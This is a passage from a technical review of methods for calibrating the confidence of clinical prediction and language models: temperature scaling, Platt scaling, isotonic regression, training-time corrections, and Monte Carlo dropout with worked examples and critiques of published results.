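The 100 chest-pain answers have one confidence value each, so the developer would convert each value $c$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, divide by the temperature $T$ and convert back. The best $T$ is about 2.7. It changes confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45 to 0.75, 0.60 and 0.48, close to the actual accuracies of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, though real data rarely fit this well. The NLL falls from 0.76 to 0.61.

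Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which fits a single number, to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried matrix scaling, which computes each new logit from all the old ones and fits 10,100 numbers for 100 categories. It overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling can also fail on a small calibration set if the model gets every case right. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fitted correction makes the model completely certain. A model with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no errors on 50 questions. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, which at least prevents the correction from adding confidence.

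### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with two numbers. For a predicted probability $\hat{p}$, the corrected probability is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\,\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}})}}.$$

This is the regression that gives the calibration slope $b$, used here to adjust the predictions as well as assess them. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$ gives temperature scaling for two outcomes.

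The intercept $a$ matters when predictions are consistently too high or too low. With two outcomes, temperature scaling can move a probability towards or away from 50%, but not across it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows how this limits correction for models that are usually wrong. Gemma 3 1B, a very small chat model, answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly but stated high confidence, giving an ECE of 0.687. Because temperature scaling could not lower any confidence from above 50% to below it, an error of at least 0.245 was unavoidable, and the measured ECE was 0.262. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.030.

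Shen fitted these corrections on 200 questions per task. Either method slightly harmed a model that was already well calibrated, raising the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions from 0.023 to 0.033. A developer should therefore compare the corrected scores with the raw ones on separate cases before adopting a correction.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. The software finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes in squared error. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at each of four confidence levels, and 60%, 75%, 70% and 90% of them are right, from the lowest level to the highest. Accuracy is lower at the third level than at the second, so the software merges the two and assigns 72.5% to both.

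This flexibility helps when the calibration curve has a bend that two numbers cannot describe, but it requires more data. If 80% of the answers on a step are right, the standard error of that figure is 9 percentage points with 20 answers and 4 points with 100. Getting the smaller error on each of ten steps would take 1,000 cases. The top step is especially unreliable, because if the few most confident calibration answers all happen to be right, the function gives 100% to every later answer with equal or higher confidence.

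*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about radiology images. On open-ended questions, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.035. When each bin held the same number of answers, the error left after either method was about 0.10, so the correction was less complete than the ECE suggests.

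*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a weaker result for linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Platt scaling reduced their average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, and isotonic regression did worse on the small samples. Only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style had an ECE below 0.05. With a few hundred cases, Platt scaling is the safer first choice for a single risk or confidence score, and temperature scaling for a classifier with several labels.

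### Why the order of cases hardly changes

With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of cases by confidence. Confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same $T$ keeps the larger gaps larger. A clinic that reviews the least certain tenth of patients therefore reviews the same patients and catches the same errors as before.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by confidence, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example of two cases, the first with logits of −2, −3 and −3 and the second with 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T = 1$ the first has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At $T = 3$ the second has the higher confidence, 0.428 against 0.411, because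 the first has two moderately likely alternatives and the higher temperature raises the probability of both. Such swaps happen only when the logits are finely matched. In the image classifiers that Rabanser and Papernot tested, temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the ranking of errors largely unchanged.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes choosing the temperature that gives the lowest AURC instead of the best likelihood. Changing the temperature can only slightly reorder predictions by confidence. This method makes the most of that reordering, but the temperature it selects may not calibrate the model.

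Platt scaling preserves the order of patients by risk as long as $b$ is positive, but its intercept can change which patients are closest to 50%. With $b = 1$ and the intercept of −1.04 from the coronary artery example, a predicted 74% becomes 50%, so a clinic that reviews the patients nearest 50% would review different patients. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it creates ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases only one level remained, which leaves a clinic no basis for choosing whom to review.

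Better ranking requires information that the original confidence does not contain. Byun and colleagues gave Platt scaling a second input, a score for how much a model's answers vary and shift when the image is slightly altered. Across eight models, this raised the error-detection AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points overall and 7.3 points on open-ended questions, but the gains on closed questions were inconsistent. Computing the score requires 20 extra answers per question, which takes far more computation than the correction itself.

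### Corrections made during training

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence while they train the model. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct label from 100%. With four options and 10% smoothing, the correct option's target is 92.5% and each of the others gets 2.5%. The loss is then lowest when the correct option's logit is 3.6 higher than each of the others, so training no longer favors widening the gap indefinitely.

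However, label smoothing can make confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found this consistently across various large tasks and network designs. Label smoothing reduces the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which brings the scores of right and wrong answers closer together. Temperature scaling is a better choice for a system that sends uncertain cases to a clinician, because it can lower confidence without damaging the ranking.

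Calibration often worsens when developers train chat models to give answers that people prefer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a calibration-aware form of fine-tuning on material from the relevant field. Up to a point, this can restore calibration without reducing performance. Further fine-tuning for accuracy worsens calibration again, so the paper proposes adding a penalty for calibration error to the training loss. A hospital can use these methods only if it can retrain the model.

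Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment, a method designed for clinical notes, in *CURA*. They fine-tuned a clinical language model on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV to predict one outcome, such as death within seven days. They then froze the model, so that it turned each note into a fixed list of numbers, and trained 32 small classifiers on those lists. The predicted risk is the average of the 32 outputs.

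Two terms in the training loss are new. If $a$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and $u$ is the prediction's uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (a 50% risk), the first term is

$$-(1-a)\log u - a\log(1-u),$$

multiplied by 0.5. For a predicted risk of 2%, $u$ is 0.14. The term before multiplication is then 0.19 if the patient survives and 1.92 if the patient dies, so confident mistakes cost about ten times as much. The second term finds the 100 or 200 most similar patients in the training data and pulls the prediction towards their event rate, most strongly when that rate is close to 50%. It works like label smoothing with a different target for each patient, though at the weight used it moves a label by no more than one percentage point.

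Wang and colleagues tested CURA on five tasks, with about 323,000 hospital stays for the two tasks on death after discharge and 142,000 for the others. The table shows the Brier scores for BioGPT, one of three language models they used. Standard training uses the same 32 classifiers without the two new terms. The last column is the score for giving every patient the average risk, calculated from the event rates.

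| Outcome | Event rate | Standard training | CURA | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

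CURA improved the Brier score on all five tasks and raised the AUROC for death within seven days from 0.852 to 0.892. But on every task, its Brier score and NLL were still worse than those from predicting the average risk for every patient. For death within seven days, its NLL was 0.075, compared with about 0.050 for the average risk. CURA can rank patients by risk, which a constant prediction cannot do, but clinicians should not assume its percentages are accurate.

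A likely cause is that the training loss gave extra weight to the rarer outcome. If each death counts ten times, the loss is lowest when the predicted odds of death are ten times the true odds. The intercept in Platt scaling can remove this bias with almost no extra computation. Wang and colleagues compared CURA with MC dropout and deep ensembles but not with Platt or temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a new training method. In two of the tasks, early discharge and time in intensive care, the clinician already knew the outcome when writing the summary.

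### Logistic calibration after MC dropout

*Calibrated Transformer Fusion for Dual-View Low-Energy CESM Classification* (Alkurdi and Sallow, 2026) combined the two approaches for breast images. The transformer merges features from two X-ray views and classifies each breast as normal or as having a benign or malignant finding. The data covered 566 breasts in 326 patients.

Without dropout at prediction time, the Brier score was 0.065 and the ECE was 0.071. Averaging ten MC dropout runs reduced these to 0.047 and 0.052. Adding Platt scaling (called "logistic calibration" in the paper) reduced them further to 0.024 and 0.033. The calibration step lowered the Brier score by 0.023, slightly more than the 0.018 reduction from MC dropout.

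The comparison does not cleanly separate the two effects. The average AUROC rose from 0.987 to 0.992 when calibration was added, but Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot change the AUROC of a given set of predictions, so the versions probably also differed in their training runs. When Alkurdi and Sallow reran the full version, the ECE was again about 0.034, but the Brier score was 0.037, which removes more than half of its apparent gain from calibration. They also did not test calibration without MC dropout, so it is unclear whether its ten runs were needed for good probabilities.

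### What a calibration set must contain

A calibration set should resemble the cases the system will process, with the same kinds of patients, style of notes and proportion of difficult cases. The model version and prompt must also match those staff will use. Each case needs a reliable label, and the set must include enough cases the model gets wrong to show where its confidence is too high.

The best temperature depends on the type of question as much as on the model. For stated confidence from Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions designed around common misconceptions. Using the second temperature on the science questions would turn a stated 95% into 58%, although the model got 88% of those questions right. Corrections can transfer better between similar tasks. Byun and colleagues fitted their extended correction on each of three radiology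 datasets and found that the choice of dataset made fairly little difference.

When judging whether a calibration set is large enough, the number of events or errors is more informative than the total number of cases. Byun and colleagues found that their three-parameter correction stabilised at about 100 to 200 labelled examples, but the models often got those questions wrong, and a rare outcome needs far more cases. If the calibration set contains 25 deaths, a corrected risk of 5% has a 95% interval of roughly 3.4% to 7.2% from chance alone. With 200 deaths, the interval narrows to about 4.4% to 5.7%.

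Checking the correction requires a second set of cases. *External validation of clinical prediction models* warns that even the suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it can give imprecise estimates of calibration, and recommends simulating the planned study to find the right size. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows the effect of small samples in 100 simulated tests of a well-calibrated COVID-19 model. Each test had 100 patients and about 43 events, and the calibration curves scattered widely around the diagonal.

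A calibration set from another site may have the wrong disease rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a model for lung clots in an emergency department where 10% of tested patients have one, and the model is then used in a clinic where the rate is 2%. If patients with clots look the same in both places, and so do patients without them, the odds of a clot for any given set of findings are 5.4 times lower at the clinic. A clinic patient with a reported risk of 30% has a true risk of about 7%. The same error arises when a developer calibrates a flu model in winter and a clinic uses it in summer.

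Something similar seems to have happened in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. The model, an older type of classifier, not a transformer, systematically overestimated the risk among 443 patients from another centre, 43 of whom had the outcome. Recalibration can correct such an overestimate, but it can't improve the model's weak AUROC of 0.689 at that centre.

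If only the disease rate differs, the new site can keep the slope and refit the intercept, which takes fewer local cases than fitting both. In the lung-clot example, the intercept would fall by 1.7. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it leaves a 50% risk at 50%. If the scanners, the style of the notes or the mix of illnesses also differ, the site needs enough local cases to refit the slope as well, and must repeat the check as its patients and records change.

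## Running Monte Carlo dropout step by step

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling adjust the scores from a single run of the model, so two patients with the same scores get the same corrected confidence. The spread of predictions in Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) shows how much the prediction changes when parts of the network are missing, which a single run cannot show.

### The algorithm

The developer needs a trained model with dropout layers and software that can control them. For each case, the system takes these steps:

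1. It leaves dropout on. At a rate of 0.2, this sets about a fifth of the units in each dropout layer to zero, at random, and multiplies the others by 1.25 to keep the total signal about the same.
2. It runs the case through the network and stores the probabilities.
3. It repeats this with a new random choice of units until it has completed $M$ passes.
4. It averages the $M$ probabilities for each label and reports the label with the highest average.
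5. It calculates how much the passes differ.

If $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability of label $k$ in pass $m$, the averaged prediction is

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}.$$

Averaging can lower confidence a great deal. Suppose one pass gives pneumonia a probability of 95% and another gives it 15%. The first pass has 95% confidence in pneumonia and the second has 85% confidence in no pneumonia, but the average probability of pneumonia is 55%. If every pass gives the same wrong answer with 95% confidence, the average is still 95%, so MC dropout leaves that error unchanged.

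The spread depends on how the network reaches its prediction. Two networks might both give a patient an 88% risk of sepsis, from a logit of 2, when dropout is off. In one network a single unit supplies the whole logit, and in the other 20 units supply 0.1 each. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the first network's risk is 92% in most passes but falls to 50% in about one pass in five. The second network's risk usually stays between about 85% and 90%. MC dropout is useful if predictions for unfamiliar patients tend to be fragile like the first network's.

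Because the passes are random, a patient near the threshold for review may get a flag on one run and none on the next. The developer can prevent this by fixing the random seed, which gives every case the same $M$ sets of dropped units.

### Why the passes might represent plausible models

Training produces one set of weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, but many other sets would fit the training cases about as well. If only 40 of those cases had a rare disease, these alternatives could give very different predictions for the next patient who might have it. A Bayesian prediction averages over all of them. With $\omega$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data,

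$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega,$$

where the posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$ is the probability of each set of weights given the data.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a model with 108 million parameters. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution, $q(\omega)$. To draw from it, the software takes the learned weight matrix $M_i$ of each layer and sets random columns to zero:

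$$W_i = M_i \,\text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the dropout rate. Setting a column to zero has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it, so each dropout pass is one draw from $q$.

It remains to make $q$ resemble the posterior. The standard approach, variational inference, minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is equivalent to minimising

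$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int q(\omega)\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \text{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr).$$

The first term measures how badly the draws fit the $N$ training cases. Gal and Ghahramani estimate it with one random draw per case, which for a classifier gives the usual cross-entropy loss with dropout on. The second term keeps $q$ close to the prior $p(\omega)$, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. They show that this term reduces approximately to weight decay. The sum is therefore the loss developers already minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. If the argument holds, any network trained this way already contains an approximate posterior, which can be used without retraining.

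The argument has conditions. It assumes dropout before every layer of weights, and it ties the weight decay $\lambda$ to the prior:

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-r)\,l^2}{2N\tau},$$

where $l$ sets how small the prior expects the weights to be and $\tau$ is 1 for classification. With the same prior and twice as many training cases, the developer should halve the weight decay, but in practice developers usually choose it for accuracy. A further limit is that training finds the best distribution of this form, which may still be far from the true posterior.

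Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method with a network that reads handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps and ran 100 passes at each angle. At some angles the network classified the image as a 5, but the probabilities varied between passes from nearly 0 to nearly 1, a clear sign that the classification was unreliable. This network had dropout only before its last layer, so it did not meet the first condition.

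They also trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide levels and asked for predictions far beyond the period covered by the data. The predictions were wrong with or without MC dropout. In a network with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, the spread of the MC dropout predictions grew with distance from the data, as it should. With tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1, the spread stayed bounded. The uncertainty estimate for an unfamiliar patient can therefore depend on the network's design as well as what it has learned.

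### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

The entropy of a prediction measures how evenly it spreads probability over the labels. It is zero when one label has 100% and highest when all labels are equally likely. The predictive entropy, or total entropy, is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{p}_k\log\bar{p}_k.$$

The expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual passes:

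$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr).$$

Their difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \bar{H}.$$

Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because it is high when the case is ambiguous to each version of the network. They usually interpret mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, because it is high when different versions give different answers. Mutual information is also called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, after a method that uses it to choose which cases experts should label. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) used a similar split to choose cases to label with another kind of Bayesian neural network.

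Suppose a model runs five passes for each of two breathless patients to estimate the probability of a lung clot. For patient A, every pass gives 0.6. For patient B, the passes give 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.10, which also average 0.6. The entropies below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Measure | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability of a clot | 0.60 | 0.60 |
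| Total entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Expected entropy | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.32 |
| Variance of the passes | 0 | 0.14 |

For patient A, every pass gives a probability near 0.5, suggesting that the findings are ambiguous. For patient B, most passes give either a fairly high or a fairly low probability, so their predictions conflict, perhaps because the training data included too few similar patients.

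The same split applies to variance. A yes-or-no outcome with a 60% probability has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For patient A, all of it is aleatoric. For patient B, 0.14 is epistemic, coming from differences between passes, and the remaining 0.10 is the average of $p(1-p)$ within each pass. With more than two labels, each label has its own variance, so the developer must decide whether to use the top label's variance, the largest variance or the sum.

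Many systems do not use the split. Hossain and colleagues accept or defer a case by a confidence score based only on the averaged prediction:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log K}.$$

The score is 1 when the model is completely certain and 0 when all $K$ labels are equally likely. Patients A and B both score 1 − 0.673/0.693 = 0.03, so any threshold treats them alike. This rule does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, even though MC dropout supplies the probabilities. The score is also not a probability. The four-option case in which chlamydia had a probability of 83% scores only 0.57, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.7 would defer it.

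A rule based only on the variance of the passes would accept Patient A's prediction, which is little better than a coin toss, because its variance is zero. Chauhan, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous patient state attention model for addressing irregularity in electronic health records*, used the variance of 25 passes of a model that predicts death in hospital to select intensive-care patients for referral. A clinic that wants to review both A and B needs to use total entropy or two separate thresholds. Mutual information can never exceed total entropy, so a strict limit on total entropy also catches the cases where the passes differ most, but it sends the clinician many ordinary ambiguous cases too.

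### Choosing the dropout rate

The simplest choice is to keep the dropout rate used in training, usually 0.1 for BERT-family models such as BioBERT and PubMedBERT. Gal and Ghahramani's argument applies to that rate because the weights were fitted with that share of units dropped. Some developers set a higher rate at prediction time, which makes the predictions vary more, but the network was not trained with that many units dropped.

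Hossain and colleagues measured the effect by running PubMedBERT on MedMCQA with 15 passes at several dropout rates. The top row gives the results with dropout off.

| Rate at prediction time | Accuracy | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 46.5% | 0.255 | 0.376 |
| 0.1 | 46.5% | 0.156 | 0.377 |
| 0.2 | 46.6% | 0.083 | 0.390 |
| 0.3 | 43.9% | 0.031 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.010 | 0.593 |

A dropout rate of 0.5 gives the best ECE but produces the worst model. The network loses so many units that it answers only a third of the questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its confidence falls to match, so its calibration looks almost perfect, but no answer reaches the acceptance threshold of 0.7. A developer who chose the rate by ECE alone would pick this setting. Negative log-likelihood on held-out cases is a better criterion because it also penalises the loss of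 information, and developers should check accuracy and AURC alongside it. Hossain and colleagues chose a rate of 0.2.

### Choosing the number of passes and the layers

The average of $M$ passes has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the passes. For patient B, $s$ is 0.37, so the standard error would be 17 percentage points with five passes, 8 with 20 and 5 with 50. If $s$ were only 5 points, ten passes would bring the standard error below 2 points. Twenty passes are therefore ample for most stable predictions but leave noticeable noise in the uncertain predictions the method is meant to find.

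Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the average. In the PubMedBERT test, at a dropout rate of 0.2, the ECE was 0.118 with five passes, 0.096 with ten, 0.083 with 20 and 0.071 with 50. Hossain and colleagues describe the results as stable from ten passes upward, though the ECE was still improving slowly at 50. Using too few passes can also make the answers less accurate than the ordinary model's. Accuracy was 44.8% with five passes and 46.9% with 50, compared with 46.5% for the ordinary model.

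Using few passes also makes the spread look too small. The usual variance formula, which divides by $M$, underestimates the true variance by 20% on average with five passes and by 5% with 20. Mutual information has a similar bias. A threshold chosen with five passes would therefore flag more cases if the clinic later switched to 50. The developer should choose the threshold, and fit any temperature applied to the averaged predictions, with the same number of passes that the clinic will use.

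The choice of dropout layers determines which uncertainty the passes can reveal. A BERT-type encoder normally has dropout after the token embeddings, on the attention weights, after the main steps of each layer and before the final classifier. Leaving all of it on comes closest to the Bayesian argument. If dropout is on only before the classifier, the encoder runs just once per patient, and the system can repeat the small final step hundreds of times with almost no extra computation. But every pass then starts from the same encoding of the note. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar abbreviation incorrectly, that error affects every pass, and the spread of predictions may stay small.

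Each layer could have its own dropout rate, but testing them all is impractical because four candidate rates for each of 12 layers would give almost 17 million combinations.

### What the passes cost

Hossain and colleagues measured the time and graphics memory that Bio_ClinicalBERT, an encoder trained on clinical notes, needs for a prediction.

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 32 ms | 0.43 GB |
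| MC dropout, 5 passes | 33 ms | 0.43 GB |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 60 ms | 0.43 GB |
| MC dropout, 20 passes | 119 ms | 0.43 GB |
| MC dropout, 50 passes | 299 ms | 0.43 GB |
| Deep ensemble of 5 models | 31 ms | 2.85 GB |

Memory use stays constant because all passes use the same stored weights. Five passes took hardly longer than one, which suggests that a single pass leaves much of the processor idle. From ten passes upward, each extra pass added about 6 ms. These times will differ on other hardware.

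A third of a second makes no practical difference for one discharge summary. Processing a million archived notes one after another would take about 33 hours with 20 passes and about nine with a single pass. The ensemble was as fast as a single pass in this test, but it used more than six times the memory and requires training five models. MC dropout therefore suits a hospital with one trained model and a small graphics card. If a hospital has spare memory and a training budget, it can also consider an ensemble.

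### Objections to the Bayesian reading

The most serious theoretical objection to Monte Carlo dropout is that its uncertainty estimate may not shrink as data accumulate. In a Bayesian analysis, more evidence reduces uncertainty about the weights. If six of ten patients respond to a drug, the estimated response rate of 60% has a standard error of 15 percentage points. With 600 responders out of 1,000, it is 1.5 points. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the uncertainty from dropout at a fixed rate does not shrink when the extra data repeat the old. Copying every training case any number of times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread of predictions across passes also stay the same.

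Osband and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived. Copies of a record contain no new information about patients, and a hospital that doubled its training set with new patients would get different weights. Their proof also keeps the weight penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula reduces it as the data grow. But the problem remains, because the developer sets the share of units dropped and more data doesn't change it.

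*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) also objects to the shape of the distribution. Suppose a model has two weights, and training sets them to 3 and 2. Dropout can produce only four versions of this model: (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Even if it is clear from the data that the first weight lies between 2.9 and 3.1, dropout still sets it to zero in two of the four versions and never to 2.95. It would produce these zeros whatever the data were.

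Le Folgoc and colleagues tested MC dropout on a small regression problem with ten weights and a known answer. Dropout could produce 1,024 versions of the fitted model, but none matched the true model, so the approximation gave the true model zero probability. Bell-shaped distributions around the fitted weights gave it a positive probability density. They conclude that MC dropout is essentially non-Bayesian and recommend fitting such distributions instead, although these take more work to train.

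The zero probability is a minor problem for a clinic, since an ensemble of five networks has only five sets of weights, none exactly right, and can still give useful warnings. A more important limitation is that the spread of the passes reflects sensitivity to missing units, which may or may not coincide with epistemic uncertainty about a patient. High mutual information is therefore evidence of that uncertainty only to the extent that tests confirm the link.

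The dropout rate is also less arbitrary than the objections suggest if the developer trains the network with it. Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on the carbon dioxide data. The spreads differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) explain that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread by shrinking its weights, but only up to a point, because a network with weights near zero no longer fits the data. They accept that a fixed rate is a flaw and propose learning the rate during training.

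To make this possible, they replace the on-or-off switch for each unit with a value that is usually close to 0 or 1 but can change smoothly, so ordinary training can adjust the rate along with the weights. They also restore a term of the variational loss that developers can ignore when the rate is fixed. For a layer with $K$ inputs, it is proportional to

$$-\frac{K}{N}\,\bigl[-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)\bigr].$$

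This term is lowest at a dropout rate of 0.5, so it pushes the rate up, but its influence falls as the number of training cases $N$ rises. For a layer of 1,024 units, the factor $K/N$ is about 102 with ten training cases and 0.1 with 10,000. With 10,000 cases, the fit to the data dominates and pushes the rate down.

Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on artificial data from a straight line with known noise. With ten data points, the learned rates were close to 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty was also lower. On several standard regression datasets, the rate for the input layer dropped almost to zero, which suggests that using one rate for the whole network is often a poor choice.

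Learning the dropout rate addresses the objection that the rate ignores the data, but not the objection to the shape of the distribution. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learned rates improve the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how close it gets to the exact Bayesian answer or how quickly. Learning the rate also requires training, so a hospital adding MC dropout to a finished model could no longer avoid retraining, which is the method's main convenience.

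### Two clinical variants

Kernel dropout is another way to avoid a fixed rate. Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *From Uncertainty to Trust*, designed it for small collections of medical text. A pre-trained language model turns each text into features, a squared kernel transforms them so that the classifier can use more complex patterns, and a classifier with MC dropout produces the predictions. The probability of keeping a unit gets a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1:

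$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta).$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like counts of earlier successes and failures, and the data add to these counts, so the developer can express a belief about the rate without fixing it. But the formulas do not define success for a unit that the software switches off at random. With more data, a Beta distribution settles on the observed share of successes, so the rate would not necessarily fall towards zero as it tends to in concrete dropout.

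Azam and colleagues report that other kernels did about 5% worse than the squared one. However, one of the three datasets has 152 clinical notes for training and 51 for testing, and another has only 100 cases in total. A difference of 5 percentage points on 51 notes is two or three notes, so the same kernel may not be best for a hospital's own records.

*CLIN-LLM* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary MC dropout inside a larger system that suggests a diagnosis and a treatment. The researchers trained BioBERT on symptom descriptions from a public set of 1,200 cases, 50 for each of 24 diseases. BioBERT encodes the description once, a small network encodes vital signs such as temperature and oxygen saturation, and the classifier then makes repeated passes over the combined result with dropout on. If the variance across passes exceeds a threshold, the system flags the case for expert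 review. Otherwise, the system retrieves similar conversations between doctors and patients, and a second language model drafts a treatment plan. Rules then check the plan for inappropriate antibiotics and drug interactions.

The system flagged about 18% of the 240 validation cases, or 43, and its accuracy was 98%, which means about five errors. Even if the flagged cases included every error, about 38 of the 43 diagnoses were correct. That much review may be acceptable for safety, but a variance threshold can create a lot of review work when the model is rarely wrong. Hasan and colleagues also chose the threshold on the validation set, so the share of flagged cases could differ for new patients.

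### Why the method fits large generative models poorly

Developers often train large generative models without dropout because these models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they need less protection against memorising it. Software can still switch off random units when such a model answers a question, but the argument that training has already fitted an approximate posterior no longer applies. Because the model was not trained with units missing, the spread may mostly reflect how badly losing them disrupts it. PubMedBERT's accuracy fell to 33% at a dropout rate of 0.5, which shows what can happen when a network loses more units than its training prepared it for.

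Monte Carlo dropout is harder to run on free-text answers. Generating a 300-token answer 20 times produces 6,000 tokens, and the system then has to decide which of the 20 differently worded answers mean the same thing. The software must also keep the same units switched off throughout each answer. If it chooses new ones at every token, each token comes from a different version of the network, and no answer comes from a single plausible set of weights. Hospitals that use a commercial model through an online service usually cannot switch its units off themselves.

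Hossain and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by sampling several answers to each question instead of using dropout. Sampling is easier, but it measures something different, because the weights stay the same and the answers vary only because the software picks each token at random according to its probability. A model that has firmly learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between samples is a poor measure of what the model has not learned.

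A hospital that fine-tunes a generative model may be able to apply Monte Carlo dropout to the weights it adds. Fine-tuning often freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, often with dropout on their inputs. Leaving that dropout on at prediction time matches how the added matrices were trained. The spread across passes would then reflect uncertainty about the fine-tuning only, because the billions of original weights, which contain most of the model's medical knowledge, would be identical in every pass.

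## What Monte Carlo dropout adds on clinical tasks

Running 20 passes with MC dropout instead of one is worthwhile only if the extra passes improve the decisions that follow. The method must either identify errors that a single pass with temperature scaling misses or perform nearly as well as a deep ensemble with less effort.

### Two versions of MedBayes-Lite

MedBayes-Lite, a system built by Hossain and colleagues, averages MC dropout passes, corrects the averaged probabilities with a method such as temperature scaling, and defers cases with confidence below a threshold. The first version of the paper appeared in November 2025. In the abstract, the researchers claimed that the system reduced overconfidence by 32% to 48% and could prevent up to 41% of diagnostic errors in simulation.

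The earlier results are broadly in line with the claim about overconfidence, since the ECE fell by 35% to 43% in the six comparisons that included it. But no experiment simulates deferral to clinicians or measures how many diagnoses they would have corrected. In a test of transfer from MIMIC-III to PubMedQA, the ECE did fall by 41%, from 0.165 to 0.097, but it can fall that far without any answer changing.

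The earlier version also has results for MIMIC-III and for commercial models such as GPT-4. On MIMIC-III, GPT-4's Clinical Uncertainty Score fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Hossain and colleagues attributed the drop partly to an adjustment that reduces a model's attention to words whose internal representation varies between passes. That adjustment requires access to the model's internal numbers, which OpenAI does not give to users of GPT-4.

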